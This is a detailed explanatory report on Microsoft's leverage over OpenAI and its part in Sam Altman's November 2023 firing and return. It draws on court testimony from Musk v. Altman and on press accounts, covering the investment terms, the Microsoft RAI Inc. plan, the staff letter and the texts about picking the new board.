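# Microsoft's role in the firing and return of Sam Altman at OpenAI, November 2023

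## What hold did Microsoft have on OpenAI before November 2023?

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had a few minutes' notice. By Sunday night Microsoft had publicly offered Altman a job. On Monday nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow him there unless the directors resigned, and late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a largely new board.

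Microsoft's hold on OpenAI came from its money, its computers, a licence and a veto over certain corporate changes, but it had no formal say in the choice of chief executive. Much of the detail became public only through *Musk v. Altman*, the suit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder and early donor, brought in 2024, with Microsoft among the defendants.

### Who ran OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015, and a nonprofit was still at the top of its corporate structure in 2023. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's merger decision, *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), describes that structure. The nonprofit owned and controlled a managing company, OpenAI GP LLC, which was responsible for the strategy, management and daily running of the capped-profit company, a subsidiary that OpenAI created in 2019 to take investors' money. Investors were entitled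 to profits up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and anything above that cap would go to the nonprofit. From 2023 they held their stakes through an entity called OpenAI Global, LLC, which was formed on 28 December 2022, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2025). Microsoft made its largest investment a few weeks after that date.

By then the nonprofit had little of its own apart from this authority. After creating the subsidiary, OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into it, according to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the text of a January 2026 ruling in Musk's case.

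The nonprofit board did not answer to OpenAI's investors, who could not vote the directors out as shareholders in an ordinary company can. Confino (2023), in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, explains why the directors could act as they did by quoting the statement in OpenAI's charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity".

Six people sat on the board in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, president and board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and AI policy researcher Helen Toner. Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner removed Altman.

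Four votes were enough because the bylaws, which dated from January 2016, let a majority of the directors remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. The same majority could dismiss the chief executive, since the nonprofit controlled the company that managed the business. The four told neither Altman nor Brockman in advance. Three other directors (Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd) had left during 2023, and on a board of nine the four would have been one vote short.

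### The money

Microsoft committed $13 billion to OpenAI in three rounds. The 2026 ruling lists the sums and the caps, and the Competition and Markets Authority describes what happened to a right to name a director.

| Agreement | Investment | Cap on Microsoft's return | Main terms alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | Exclusive cloud supply; one-year exclusive licence to commercialise one model; right to appoint a nonprofit director |
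| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | More supercomputing; wider commercial rights; right to appoint a director kept |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from 2025 | More supercomputing; wider rights to the technology; no right to appoint a director |

The three caps add up to $92 billion, the return that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, projected in a January 2023 memo to the company's board, according to trial coverage by GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, confirmed the figure on the stand and said the return could just as easily have been zero. The caps did little to restrain Microsoft. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, pointed out in July 2019 that the first was "larger than 90% of public companies", and she expected the bulk of the money to come from OpenAI's use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

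The day after the firing, Albergotti (2023) reported for the news site Semafor that Microsoft had wired OpenAI only a fraction of its $10 billion investment. The funding came in tranches, and a significant portion was cloud computing rather than cash. Albergotti relied on unnamed people familiar with the agreement, gave no figure for the fraction, and got no comment from either company. Fortune (2023) repeated the claim a day later but attributed it to Semafor, so its report is not independent confirmation.

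The part about cloud credit has better support. The Information found from internal data that the 2019 deal had included so many Azure credits that OpenAI had barely produced revenue for Azure as a customer. The Decoder cites a later report that Microsoft credits covered much of the cost of training new models. The 2023 collaboration agreement was to run for about eight years and was ten months old by November 2023, so it would be odd if Microsoft had already paid most of the cash. The report is probably right, but the size of the unpaid part is unknown.

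The money Microsoft had yet to pay OpenAI gave it leverage only if OpenAI needed the money and Microsoft was allowed to withhold it. OpenAI clearly needed it, because Fortune put its revenue at about $80 million a month and doubted that it could keep going without continual cash from Microsoft. Whether Microsoft could withhold the money is less clear. Confino noted that investors could pull future funding only as far as their original deals allowed, and Albergotti could not establish whether firing Altman had breached OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

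### The licence and the computers

Microsoft also held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, though OpenAI kept the same rights for itself. Albergotti wrote that Microsoft could keep running OpenAI's existing models on its own servers if the relationship broke down. If OpenAI had collapsed, Microsoft would therefore have lost the next models and the people who could build them, but kept the models it was already selling.

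The licence had one large exception, for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people across most kinds of work. Under the terms at the time, if OpenAI's board had declared that the company had reached AGI, Microsoft would have lost access to future models. This gave the nonprofit board serious leverage over Microsoft on paper, though it may have been weaker in practice. The programmer Simon Willison, in a history of the clause, quotes a report that the two companies had agreed, apparently in 2023, to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits.

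Microsoft was also OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing, and training and running large models takes vast numbers of specialised chips. OpenAI had to host all its models and services on Azure and buy dedicated supercomputers that Microsoft built for it. Confino called the power to withhold computing an "even bigger trump card" than the money.

Cutting off OpenAI's computing power would have hurt Microsoft too. Microsoft had built OpenAI's models into Windows, Office and the programming site GitHub, and had left its own researchers short of computing power to supply OpenAI's. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not afford two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and described the investment as a "one-way door" and "a massive dependency on OpenAI". It is unclear whether the contract let Microsoft cut supply over a change of chief executive, because the Competition and Markets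 Authority blanked out much of the relevant detail in its published decision.

Microsoft could ordinarily influence OpenAI without such threats. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the lawsuit, found a good example in the testimony of Mira Murati, later OpenAI's chief technology officer. According to her notes from 2022, the goal people inside the company cited most was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, needed to see that figure before investing up to $10 billion more. OpenAI expanded its sales team in response. In a text exchange in January 2023, Altman asked when Nadella would like ChatGPT's paid version to launch, and Nadella answered that "sooner is best". This is weaker evidence of Microsoft's influence, because Altman had already said he hoped to be ready by the end of the month, as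 OpenAI was running out of capacity.

### A veto, but no vote on the chief executive

Microsoft's one firm legal power over OpenAI's corporate affairs came from the 2019 deal, which gave investors a right to approve "Major Decisions". GeekWire found the terms in an internal OpenAI memo from June that year. Major Decisions included changes to the company's structure, distributions to partners, and any merger or dissolution. They needed a majority vote of the limited partners (the investors in the capped-profit company), weighted by how much money each had contributed.

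Microsoft had contributed 85% of the investors' money. If its $1 billion counted in full, the total was about $1.18 billion, of which all the other investors together had supplied some $180 million, or 15%. Because votes were weighted by contribution, majority rule among investors meant in practice that a decision needed Microsoft's consent, and Microsoft's vote alone was enough to carry it.

Microsoft could only refuse, however. It could block a merger that OpenAI's managers proposed, but it could not propose one or tell the managers how to run the business. The known items on the list all protect an investor's stake. They concern what the investor owns, who gets paid, and whether the company continues to exist, and replacing a chief executive changes none of these. The 2023 agreement also limited investors' votes to typical financial protections and left strategy and management to OpenAI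 GP LLC, in effect the nonprofit board. The directors would have needed Microsoft's agreement to merge OpenAI into another lab that weekend, but they needed only four of their own six votes to fire Altman.

Michael Wetter, a corporate development executive at Microsoft, testified that the company had "zero voting rights" and "no role", but that its approval right covered OpenAI's 2025 conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally bound to weigh a stated public purpose. These statements are compatible because the first is about governing OpenAI and the second is about changing its legal form. His testimony about the approval right also implies that the 2019 veto survived the later rewriting of the contracts, and so was in force in November 2023.

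Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit board either. The Competition and Markets Authority found that the 2019 and 2021 agreements entitled Microsoft to appoint a director, but Microsoft never did so, and the 2023 agreements dropped the right. The lack of an appointee probably wasn't what allowed the board to surprise Microsoft with Altman's firing. Four directors would still have been a majority on a board of seven, and since they could act by written consent without telling their own chairman, they could have left out Microsoft's appointee as well.

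### Why the directors fired Altman

On the day, the board said publicly only that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Fuller reasons came out over the next two and a half years, and nearly all concern what Altman told the directors or failed to tell them. In May 2024 Toner accused him on a podcast of withholding information, misrepresenting events at the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board", as quoted in Entrepreneur India's *We Learnt About ChatGPT Launch on X*. She said, in remarks Silicon UK also reported, that Altman had not disclosed that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, an investment fund under the company's name, and had given inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions". Toner and McCauley both testified that they learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. McCauley called this "extremely concerning",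 while Toner was by then "used to the board not being very informed". Altman answered that ChatGPT was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. Sutskever had meanwhile sent the other three some seventy pages of internal messages and notes, which listed "Lying" first among Altman's habits.

Murati, who was not a director, supported part of this under oath, testifying that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). The day after the firing, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, assured staff in a memo that the decision had nothing to do with "malfeasance" or with the company's safety practices. The memo conflicts less with these accounts than it seems to,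 since Toner's complaint was that Altman misdescribed those practices to the board.

One of the grievances involved Microsoft. The two companies had a joint safety board to review models before release, and in 2022, by several accounts, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 on users in India without that board's approval. Windows Central, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, adds that an independent director heard about the test from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the *Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, gives much the same account, so the two may well share a source. It also reports that Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and that Toner later learned it had approved one.

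Two further accounts make the India test hard to doubt. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* says that *The New Yorker* reached the same finding in April 2026 after more than 100 interviews, and that the test ran through Microsoft's Bing search engine. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* recounts that a former OpenAI employee named Campbell later described the episode at the trial. Campbell thought the model posed no great risk, but that the company needed safety procedures that people reliably followed. Only the *New Yorker* account has OpenAI advising against the test and Microsoft going ahead anyway, so that detail is less certain. If it is right, Microsoft could test an OpenAI model on the public over OpenAI's objection, which is more practical power than anything in the Major Decisions clause.

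The Competition and Markets Authority nevertheless concluded that the dismissal was not connected to the partnership or to concerns about Microsoft. That fits the directors' complaint about India, which was that Altman had not told them.

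## How did Microsoft learn of the firing, and what did it offer Altman?

Microsoft learned of the firing from Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, whom the four directors had chosen as interim chief executive. According to an email Scott wrote that weekend, which GeekWire found among the exhibits in Musk's case, she called him and Nadella 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman at noon Pacific time on Friday 17 November. He wrote that she sounded "like she had been run over by a truck".

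### The warning

Other accounts of the call differ slightly. In one, drawn from people inside Microsoft, Nadella took the call at about 11:30, during his weekly meeting with senior executives, and the caller told him that the announcement would come within twenty minutes. In May 2026 Nadella told the jury that he had no prior knowledge of the firing, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Windows Central took his testimony to mean that he learned of it only "after the fact".

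These accounts mostly agree if one separates the decision from the announcement. Field reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that the directors signed the document ending Altman's employment on Thursday 16 November. They told Murati that night. Nadella learned of the decision a few minutes before Altman and the public, but too late to object. The directors may well have intended this, since Nadella could have warned Altman. Field and Lopatto report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over OpenAI* that Toner testified the directors took no input from Microsoft or any other investor.

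Scott's email is good evidence for the call but poor evidence for why the directors acted. Scott had taken Altman's side, had no part in the directors' discussions, and was writing to help Frank Shaw, Microsoft's head of communications, with the timeline. *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces the opening of the email, which Scott sent at 7:31 on Sunday morning with Nadella, Smith and Hood among the recipients. He offered "our best understanding of what was going on" and began with Sutskever, who he said had been "increasingly at odds with his boss". Toner later testified that what Sutskever and Murati told the directors had strengthened worries they already had, so a quarrel between Sutskever and Altman cannot be the whole explanation.

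### What the directors told Nadella

Nadella called D'Angelo, the only director he knew, and asked for details. D'Angelo said that Altman had not committed any impropriety, but otherwise only repeated the line about candour that the board was about to publish. According to The American Bazaar, Nadella testified that Microsoft's first concern was whether fraud, a security problem or an ethical violation had led to the decision.

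Nadella told the jury that the directors "never gave me a specific answer" when he asked why they had fired Altman, according to the Financial Times article *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI was ‘amateur city’*. He used "amateur city" to describe how the board had behaved. He also suggested that "jealousies" might have played a part, and said that a director should have contacted Microsoft beforehand because it was OpenAI's largest investor and strategic partner.

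Sutskever, who had voted for the firing, partly supported this criticism in testimony on the same day. He said that the process "seemed rushed", that the directors were inexperienced in such matters, and that they had received poor legal advice. His testimony concerns their competence and does not show whether their complaint about Altman was sound. Nadella agreed under questioning that a lack of candour would be grounds to dismiss a chief executive. The directors had therefore given him a reason he accepted in principle, but no example. They had examples in the dossier Sutskever had compiled, but people familiar with their thinking say they felt bound by confidentiality.

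Nadella did not wait for one before choosing a side. By Saturday morning he was sending Altman ideas.

### Two aims at once

Microsoft publicly insisted on Friday afternoon that nothing had changed. Its shares had fallen late in trading, and many of its customers had just begun to buy products that ran on OpenAI's models. Nadella's (2023) post on Microsoft's blog, *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, which he updated through the crisis, stressed a long-term agreement with "full access to everything we need" and a commitment "to Mira and the team". Murati told OpenAI's staff at a meeting that afternoon that the relationship with Microsoft was stable, according to Woo, Gardizy and colleagues in *Interim OpenAI CEO*.

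According to Microsoft insiders, executives came up with three options on a video call on Friday, in order of preference. Microsoft would first support Murati and see whether the directors would explain or reverse their decision. If they did neither, it would use its leverage, including the money it had pledged but not yet paid, to get Altman back and change the board. As a last resort, it would hire Altman and his best colleagues and rebuild OpenAI inside Microsoft.

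In practice Microsoft pursued the last two together. Fortune (2026) describes Nadella reassuring investors about Microsoft's access to the technology while he worked with Altman to press the board to reverse its decision. Microsoft had good reason to hurry because people were leaving OpenAI. Brockman resigned on Friday, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's head of research, and a few other researchers. Scott wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman that they would resign too. Nadella testified that the trouble started with people leaving and turned into talk of "creating a new company". A new company led by Altman would have been a competitor in which Microsoft had no stake.

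### Microsoft RAI Inc.

Nadella texted Altman at 7:42 on Saturday morning, Pacific time, to ask whether he was free. Altman replied that he was on a call with the board. "Good", Nadella wrote. "Call when done. I have one idea."

The texts do not describe the idea, but it was probably the one in a message from Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer, that Nadella forwarded at 8:25 that evening. Microsoft's lawyers had spent the day preparing a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (for "responsible artificial intelligence"). The papers were ready to file as soon as the Washington Secretary of State's office opened on Monday. Smith wrote that Microsoft could then fund the subsidiary and "support Sam in whatever way is needed". He added that the company was "ready to go if that's the direction we need to head", and Altman answered "kk".

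Smith's wording was conditional, and the message committed neither side. On Saturday night the subsidiary existed only as documents that Microsoft could file or throw away. Preparing them cost very little, but Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft put the cost of absorbing the OpenAI team at roughly $25 billion. That was enough to match its members' pay and their unvested equity, the stakes that OpenAI had promised them but they did not yet own.

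That is nearly twice the $13 billion that Microsoft had committed to OpenAI over more than four years. OpenAI had about 770 employees, so if all of them had come, the total would have averaged about $32 million each. Few would have received close to that, since long-serving and senior employees presumably held most of the equity. The total is only Microsoft's estimate, and the published accounts do not break it down by person or year.

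Whether $25 billion was expensive depends on how one values what Microsoft would have got for it. OpenAI was then arranging a share sale that valued it at about $86 billion, so Microsoft would have acquired the workforce for less than a third of the company's valuation. Microsoft already had a licence to the existing models, but its stake in OpenAI would have lost much of its value once the staff left. On Monday, the technology journalist Kara Swisher suggested to Nadella that he might just have got the company for free. He denied that Microsoft was trying to "get something for free". Neither mentioned the price, but by Microsoft's own figures, hiring the staff would not have been free.

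### Sunday and a third chief executive

The directors had not ruled out taking Altman back. He spoke to them by phone on Saturday morning, and he later complained to Murati that they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". On Sunday D'Angelo tried to get the others to agree on an arrangement. Altman texted Murati that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it "doesn't work" and that they needed to start preparing for "plan b".

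This text is hard to reconcile with what Nadella told Swisher the next day on her podcast, On With Kara Swisher (2023). He said of the weekend, "I quite frankly didn't engage with the OpenAI board", and added that D'Angelo was the only member he knew. Later in the interview he mentioned "my conversations with them". At the trial he denied demanding that the directors reinstate Altman, according to Shopifreaks' *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella testifies in Musk v. Altman trial* (2026). The denial may be literally true, because someone can reject a proposal without demanding a particular alternative. But if Altman's text is accurate, Nadella took Altman's side in the negotiations over how OpenAI would be run. The text is Altman's account of the conversation to an ally, and he had an interest in making Microsoft's support sound firm.

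By then the directors had lost confidence in Murati. They had expected her to steady the company, but she had been working to bring Altman and Brockman back, and her texts show that D'Angelo knew she had gone as far as rehiring Altman. Meanwhile, the directors were looking for someone else, and on Sunday they called her into a meeting without Altman and told her they had found a replacement. Altman texted to ask how it was going, because "satya and others" were anxious. "Directionally very bad", she answered. The directors wanted a new chief executive in place that night, whom she described to Altman as a "rando twitch guy". She added that she was "hoping Satya can help undo this".

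The newcomer was Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Fortune (2023) reported that late on Sunday Sutskever told OpenAI's staff that Altman would not return and that Shear would be interim chief executive. Field puts Altman's anxious question at about 2:30 on Monday morning, but that cannot be Pacific time, because Nadella had publicly welcomed Shear by name well before then. The exchange with Murati must have taken place on Sunday night, San Francisco time.

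Nadella spoke to Shear that night for the first time. He then announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would be joining Microsoft to lead "a new advanced AI research team". Microsoft's blog dates the statement 19 November, while Robison (2023), published at 3:46 a.m. Eastern time, places it early on Monday. Both are correct, because the announcement came out shortly before midnight on the west coast, when it was already Monday in the east.

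The statement also said that Microsoft remained committed to its partnership with OpenAI and looked forward to working with Shear. Microsoft was promising both to support OpenAI's new chief executive and to employ Altman and an unstated number of his staff. Nadella widened the offer on Monday, telling Swisher there would be a place for "anyone who wants to join us". Scott promised publicly that Microsoft would match their pay. Nadella compared the new unit to GitHub, LinkedIn and Mojang, the maker of Minecraft, all of which Microsoft had bought and allowed to keep their own identities. He would not tell Swisher how much money the unit would get.

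In her introduction to the interview, Swisher credits the hiring with adding $56 billion to Microsoft's market value. That was more than twice the estimated cost of the plan, though investors had not seen the estimate.

### Plan or bargaining move?

Nadella has consistently said that he would rather not have made the offer. In his deposition he called it a choice "in a world of bad choices" and "definitely not my preferred thing", and said the worst outcome would have been for OpenAI's people to leave and "go to our competition". On the stand he named Google, Musk's xAI, and a new firm started by Altman as the places he had in mind. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Nadella wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from setting up on their own and to keep employees from being "picked off" by recruiters.

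By the time of this testimony, Microsoft was a defendant and Musk's lawyers were describing the weekend as a coup that Microsoft had helped to engineer, so Nadella had reason to present the offer as purely defensive. But he had told Swisher much the same on 20 November 2023, before Musk sued. He said that Microsoft had been "happy on Friday morning", that there was a lot of competition for AI talent, and that he wanted Microsoft to be a choice for anyone who was leaving anyway. He also said that he had told OpenAI over the weekend that he would be happy for Altman to return.

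Nadella's claim in the same interview that Microsoft could carry on alone if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow deserves more scepticism. He told Swisher: "we have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". At the trial he said he had been trying to reassure customers. He had been less confident in private. Before the 2023 investment he wrote to colleagues, "I don't want to be IBM and OpenAI to be Microsoft", referring to IBM's decision to commission an operating system from the young Microsoft, which later overtook it. A few months later he complained to Hood that "all the IP is with OpenAI". Microsoft would also have had little reason to price the OpenAI workforce at $25 billion if it already had everything it needed.

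Those emails also suggest why hiring the team might have appealed to Microsoft for its own sake. Microsoft would have owned whatever Altman's group built next and could have stopped relying on a partner whose board it did not control. But Microsoft executives later concluded that taking in OpenAI's staff could have led to long and costly litigation, and perhaps government intervention.

Microsoft's plan appears to have been real, though the company hoped not to use it. Lawyers had drafted the incorporation papers and someone had worked out the cost, neither of which a pure bluff would have required. Microsoft also began preparing offices for several hundred people. Throughout, it kept open the possibility that Altman would return to OpenAI. On Monday Nadella told Bloomberg that he wanted to work with both OpenAI and Altman, and would not say whether Altman was technically a Microsoft employee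 yet, as Jones (2023) reported in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*. He said Altman was working with Microsoft "irrespective to where Sam is".

Because the plan was real, it was more useful in bargaining. OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave far more convincingly once a company able to pay them had publicly offered them jobs, and the offer could work as a threat whether or not Nadella intended it as one. In his Tuesday message announcing that he was going back to OpenAI, Altman wrote that he had "decided to join msft on sun evening" because it was then the best path for him and the team. The transfer to Microsoft never took place, so Microsoft did not have to find the $25 billion.

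## Why did the board give way, and how much was due to Microsoft?

The directors gave way about two days after Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman. In between, nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to follow him, and Altman negotiated his return while consulting three Microsoft executives by text about who should sit on the new board.

### The staff letter

The staff wanted all the directors to resign, Altman and Brockman to return, and the board to appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd". Taylor was a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Hurd had left OpenAI's board earlier that year. The signers told the directors that they were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. If the board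 refused, the signers "may choose to resign" and join the new Microsoft subsidiary. They said Microsoft "has assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees". They promised to act "imminently", but the word "may" meant that signing committed nobody to leaving.

The number of signatures rose quickly on Monday 20 November. Fox Business counted more than 500 from a workforce of about 770, or roughly two-thirds. Jones (2023) reported in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* that the total was above 700 by that evening. Field puts the eventual figure at more than 750, which would leave about twenty who did not sign.

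Murati's name came first on the letter. Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman three days earlier, also signed, which meant calling for his own resignation. Early that morning Murati texted Scott at Microsoft that they were "close to having the board resign". He asked, "For real this time?" and she replied, "It seems so", giving Sutskever's signature as the reason. She was too optimistic, because the other three directors could still outvote him. Fortune (2023) guessed that D'Angelo was the next most likely to change sides, because friends in Silicon Valley were probably putting pressure on him.

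### Why people signed

Many employees were loyal to Altman, and hundreds had posted hearts online over the weekend in support. Many were also angry that the directors had removed him without a proper explanation. On Sunday the board had added only that his "lack of transparency" had kept it from supervising the company. Toner later said on a podcast that staff had heard that either Altman would return with a new board or OpenAI would be destroyed. Employees who believed this could have signed the letter to save the company, even if they didn't think much of Altman.

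Employees also had a lot of money at stake. OpenAI was arranging a tender offer at an $86 billion valuation, in which they could sell some of their shares to outside investors. The buyers had not yet sent the money, and Fortune judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. A second tender, planned for early 2024 to let early investors cash out, was also in doubt.

Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* cites a Business Insider report that OpenAI salaries typically started at $300,000, with equity worth about $2 million over four years. On those figures, a new employee's equity was worth about $500,000 a year, well above the salary, and people who had joined when OpenAI was worth far less presumably stood to gain much more.

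Several current and former employees told Business Insider that the threat to join Microsoft was a bluff. One said nobody wanted to work there and called it the slowest of the big technology companies. Microsoft had promised to match their pay, but only verbally, and one employee doubted the company would ever make up for their lost equity. Some said they felt pressure to sign the letter. Another did not think Altman was the best chief executive but stood to lose millions of dollars if OpenAI's value collapsed.

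These accounts are believable, but they come from a handful of unnamed people speaking after the crisis, when they no longer needed Microsoft's offer, so they do not justify the word "most" in Sohail's headline. Toner gave the claim about pressure some support when she said that people at OpenAI were afraid to go against Altman because he had a history of retaliating. She was not a neutral witness, but a public list of names makes it obvious who has not signed.

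Employees could also dislike the idea of working at Microsoft and still go. The tender offer gave them a strong reason to want Altman back at OpenAI, but little reason to stay if he did not return, because the sale would probably fail even if they stayed. They would then have had to choose between Microsoft, which had promised to match their pay, and an OpenAI that had lost its leaders and perhaps most of its researchers. The directors could reasonably have believed the threat to leave even if they knew that staff hoped never to carry it out.

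### Monday's stand-off

The letter did not persuade the directors immediately. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) quotes a message in which Anna Makanju, an OpenAI vice-president, told staff that the parties were still discussing "mutually acceptable options" and would talk again in the morning.

Other investors were looking for ways to pressure the board. Some were considering writing down their OpenAI holdings to zero, according to a person familiar with the discussions cited in the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. A write-down would have made it harder for OpenAI to raise money, and seemed designed to push the directors into resigning. It was a weaker threat than the staff's letter, because it would have damaged the company only later, while the staff could leave within days.

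Nadella was telling interviewers that Microsoft would benefit whether Altman ran OpenAI or worked for Microsoft, but he was less relaxed about the board. Jones reported that Nadella complained that "surprises are bad" and wanted Microsoft to have a bigger part in OpenAI's governance, though he left open whether that meant its own board seats.

Murati asked him for a public statement supporting the whole OpenAI team. She told him it was very important not to lose researchers to "Demis or Elon" (Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Musk). OpenAI's senior staff were therefore relying on Microsoft to keep the team together as well as to frighten the board.

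### Choosing directors by text

On the morning of Tuesday 21 November Altman texted Nadella and Scott: "can we talk soon? have a positive update, ish." He later said that things looked "reasonably positive" for a board of five, and that Shear was talking to the remaining directors. Nadella, who had evidently heard an earlier version of the plan, asked whether Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, and another person were "still the plan". Altman said that Summers was confirmed and the other places were "still up in air".

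GeekWire first published the exchange from a court exhibit with many names blacked out, and later filled in most of them from a version shown at the trial. When Altman asked whether one candidate would be acceptable, Nadella answered "No", and Scott added "Strong strong no". The candidate appears to have been Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. Scott suggested Bing Gordon, a video game industry veteran, but Nadella pointed out his ties to Amazon, where Gordon had been on the board for 14 years. Nadella acknowledged on the stand that he had objected to both because of their links to companies competing with Microsoft in AI.

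This is the clearest evidence that Microsoft used the crisis to protect its own commercial interests. Nadella's stated concern was competition with Microsoft. A link to a direct competitor of OpenAI could be a conflict of interest, but the directors of a nonprofit with a duty to humanity had no obvious reason to exclude someone for having worked at Google.

The executives also suggested several candidates. Nadella proposed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, and Ursula Burns, who had run Xerox. Smith, whom Nadella had added to the thread, recommended Anne Sweeney, a former Disney television executive, and Leslie Kilgore, a former head of marketing at Netflix. Scott offered a longer list, mostly of people from technology companies. He also jokingly volunteered to leave Microsoft for six months and do the job himself, to which Nadella responded with a thumbs-down.

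In the end Altman proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. He would be chief executive again but not a director, and Taylor would handle an investigation into his firing. Smith called the arrangement too risky. "Your future would be decided by Larry", he wrote, describing Summers as smart "but so mercurial". He presumably meant that Summers would have the deciding vote if Taylor sided with Altman while D'Angelo, who had voted to fire him, did not. Altman replied, "it's bullshit but i want to save this", and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked whether he could call Summers that night, and Altman sent him the number.

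The published timings do not quite agree. GeekWire reports that the three names emerged "by evening", but it puts a later message, in which Altman thanked the group for its "partnership and trust", at 2:38 p.m. Nadella's question about calling Summers "tonight" would make sense in the afternoon, so "evening" may be wrong. Or Altman may have sent his thanks on Wednesday, after the announcement. Courthouse News places the discussion of new directors after Altman's reinstatement, which cannot be right for the main exchange, because he was still asking Microsoft to accept the terms of his return.

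In his message of thanks, Altman also told the executives he was excited to reach "a long-term configuration you can really depend on". He was promising Microsoft a more dependable OpenAI before the new board had a chance to decide what it owed Microsoft.

Nadella played down his part when Musk's lawyers questioned him about the thread in May 2026. He said that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had started the discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions, according to GeekWire, which followed the testimony through the court's audio feed. Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, reported that Nadella said he often gave advice about other companies' boards. Microsoft put forward 14 people in all. None joined the board that November, and only Desmond-Hellmann joined later, in March 2024.

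The number who joined is a poor measure of Microsoft's influence, because a company can also shape a board by ruling people out. But the thread contains few cases in which Microsoft opposed someone else's choice. It rejected Gordon, but that was its own candidate, suggested by Scott. The others it opposed were Greene, who did not get a seat, and Summers, who did. Altman clearly wanted Microsoft's approval and was willing to drop a candidate to get it, but when he had to choose, he put a deal the directors would sign ahead of Microsoft's comfort.

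Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he had suggested had a background in safety. Nadella answered that he had not thought safety was the problem, and that OpenAI needed a board with "the right sort of maturity to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up". The old directors would have disagreed, since one of their complaints was that Altman had misinformed them about safety processes. Nadella treated the crisis as a failure of management and focused on protecting the company.

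### The terms

OpenAI announced the agreement late on Tuesday. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Altman returned as chief executive, and Brockman, who had also lost his board seat on the day of the firing, came back to the company. On Wednesday Fortune (2023) reported that Altman still faced an internal investigation into his conduct.

The staff got most of what they had asked for, including Taylor, whom they had named in their letter a day before the text exchange about candidates. But one director kept his seat, although the staff had demanded that all four go, and neither Altman nor Brockman rejoined the board that November, though Altman did in 2024. Nadella welcomed the November changes as a "first essential step" towards "more stable, well-informed, and effective governance".

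Legally, the old directors made these decisions themselves. Piedmont Exedra (2026) notes that the board, including Sutskever, voted to reinstate Altman. Altman said at the trial that the outgoing directors had fired him, rehired him and appointed their successors. California Insider reports that he had earlier said on a podcast that the board had the legal power to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called "its own kind of governance failure".

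### What changed the directors' minds

Microsoft could not order the directors to take Altman back. Gulf News carried reports that Microsoft and other investors were pressing them to do so, but on Sunday they appointed Shear instead. The directors had resisted persuasion, but Microsoft announced its job offer only after they chose Shear, so their refusal cannot show how much the offer mattered.

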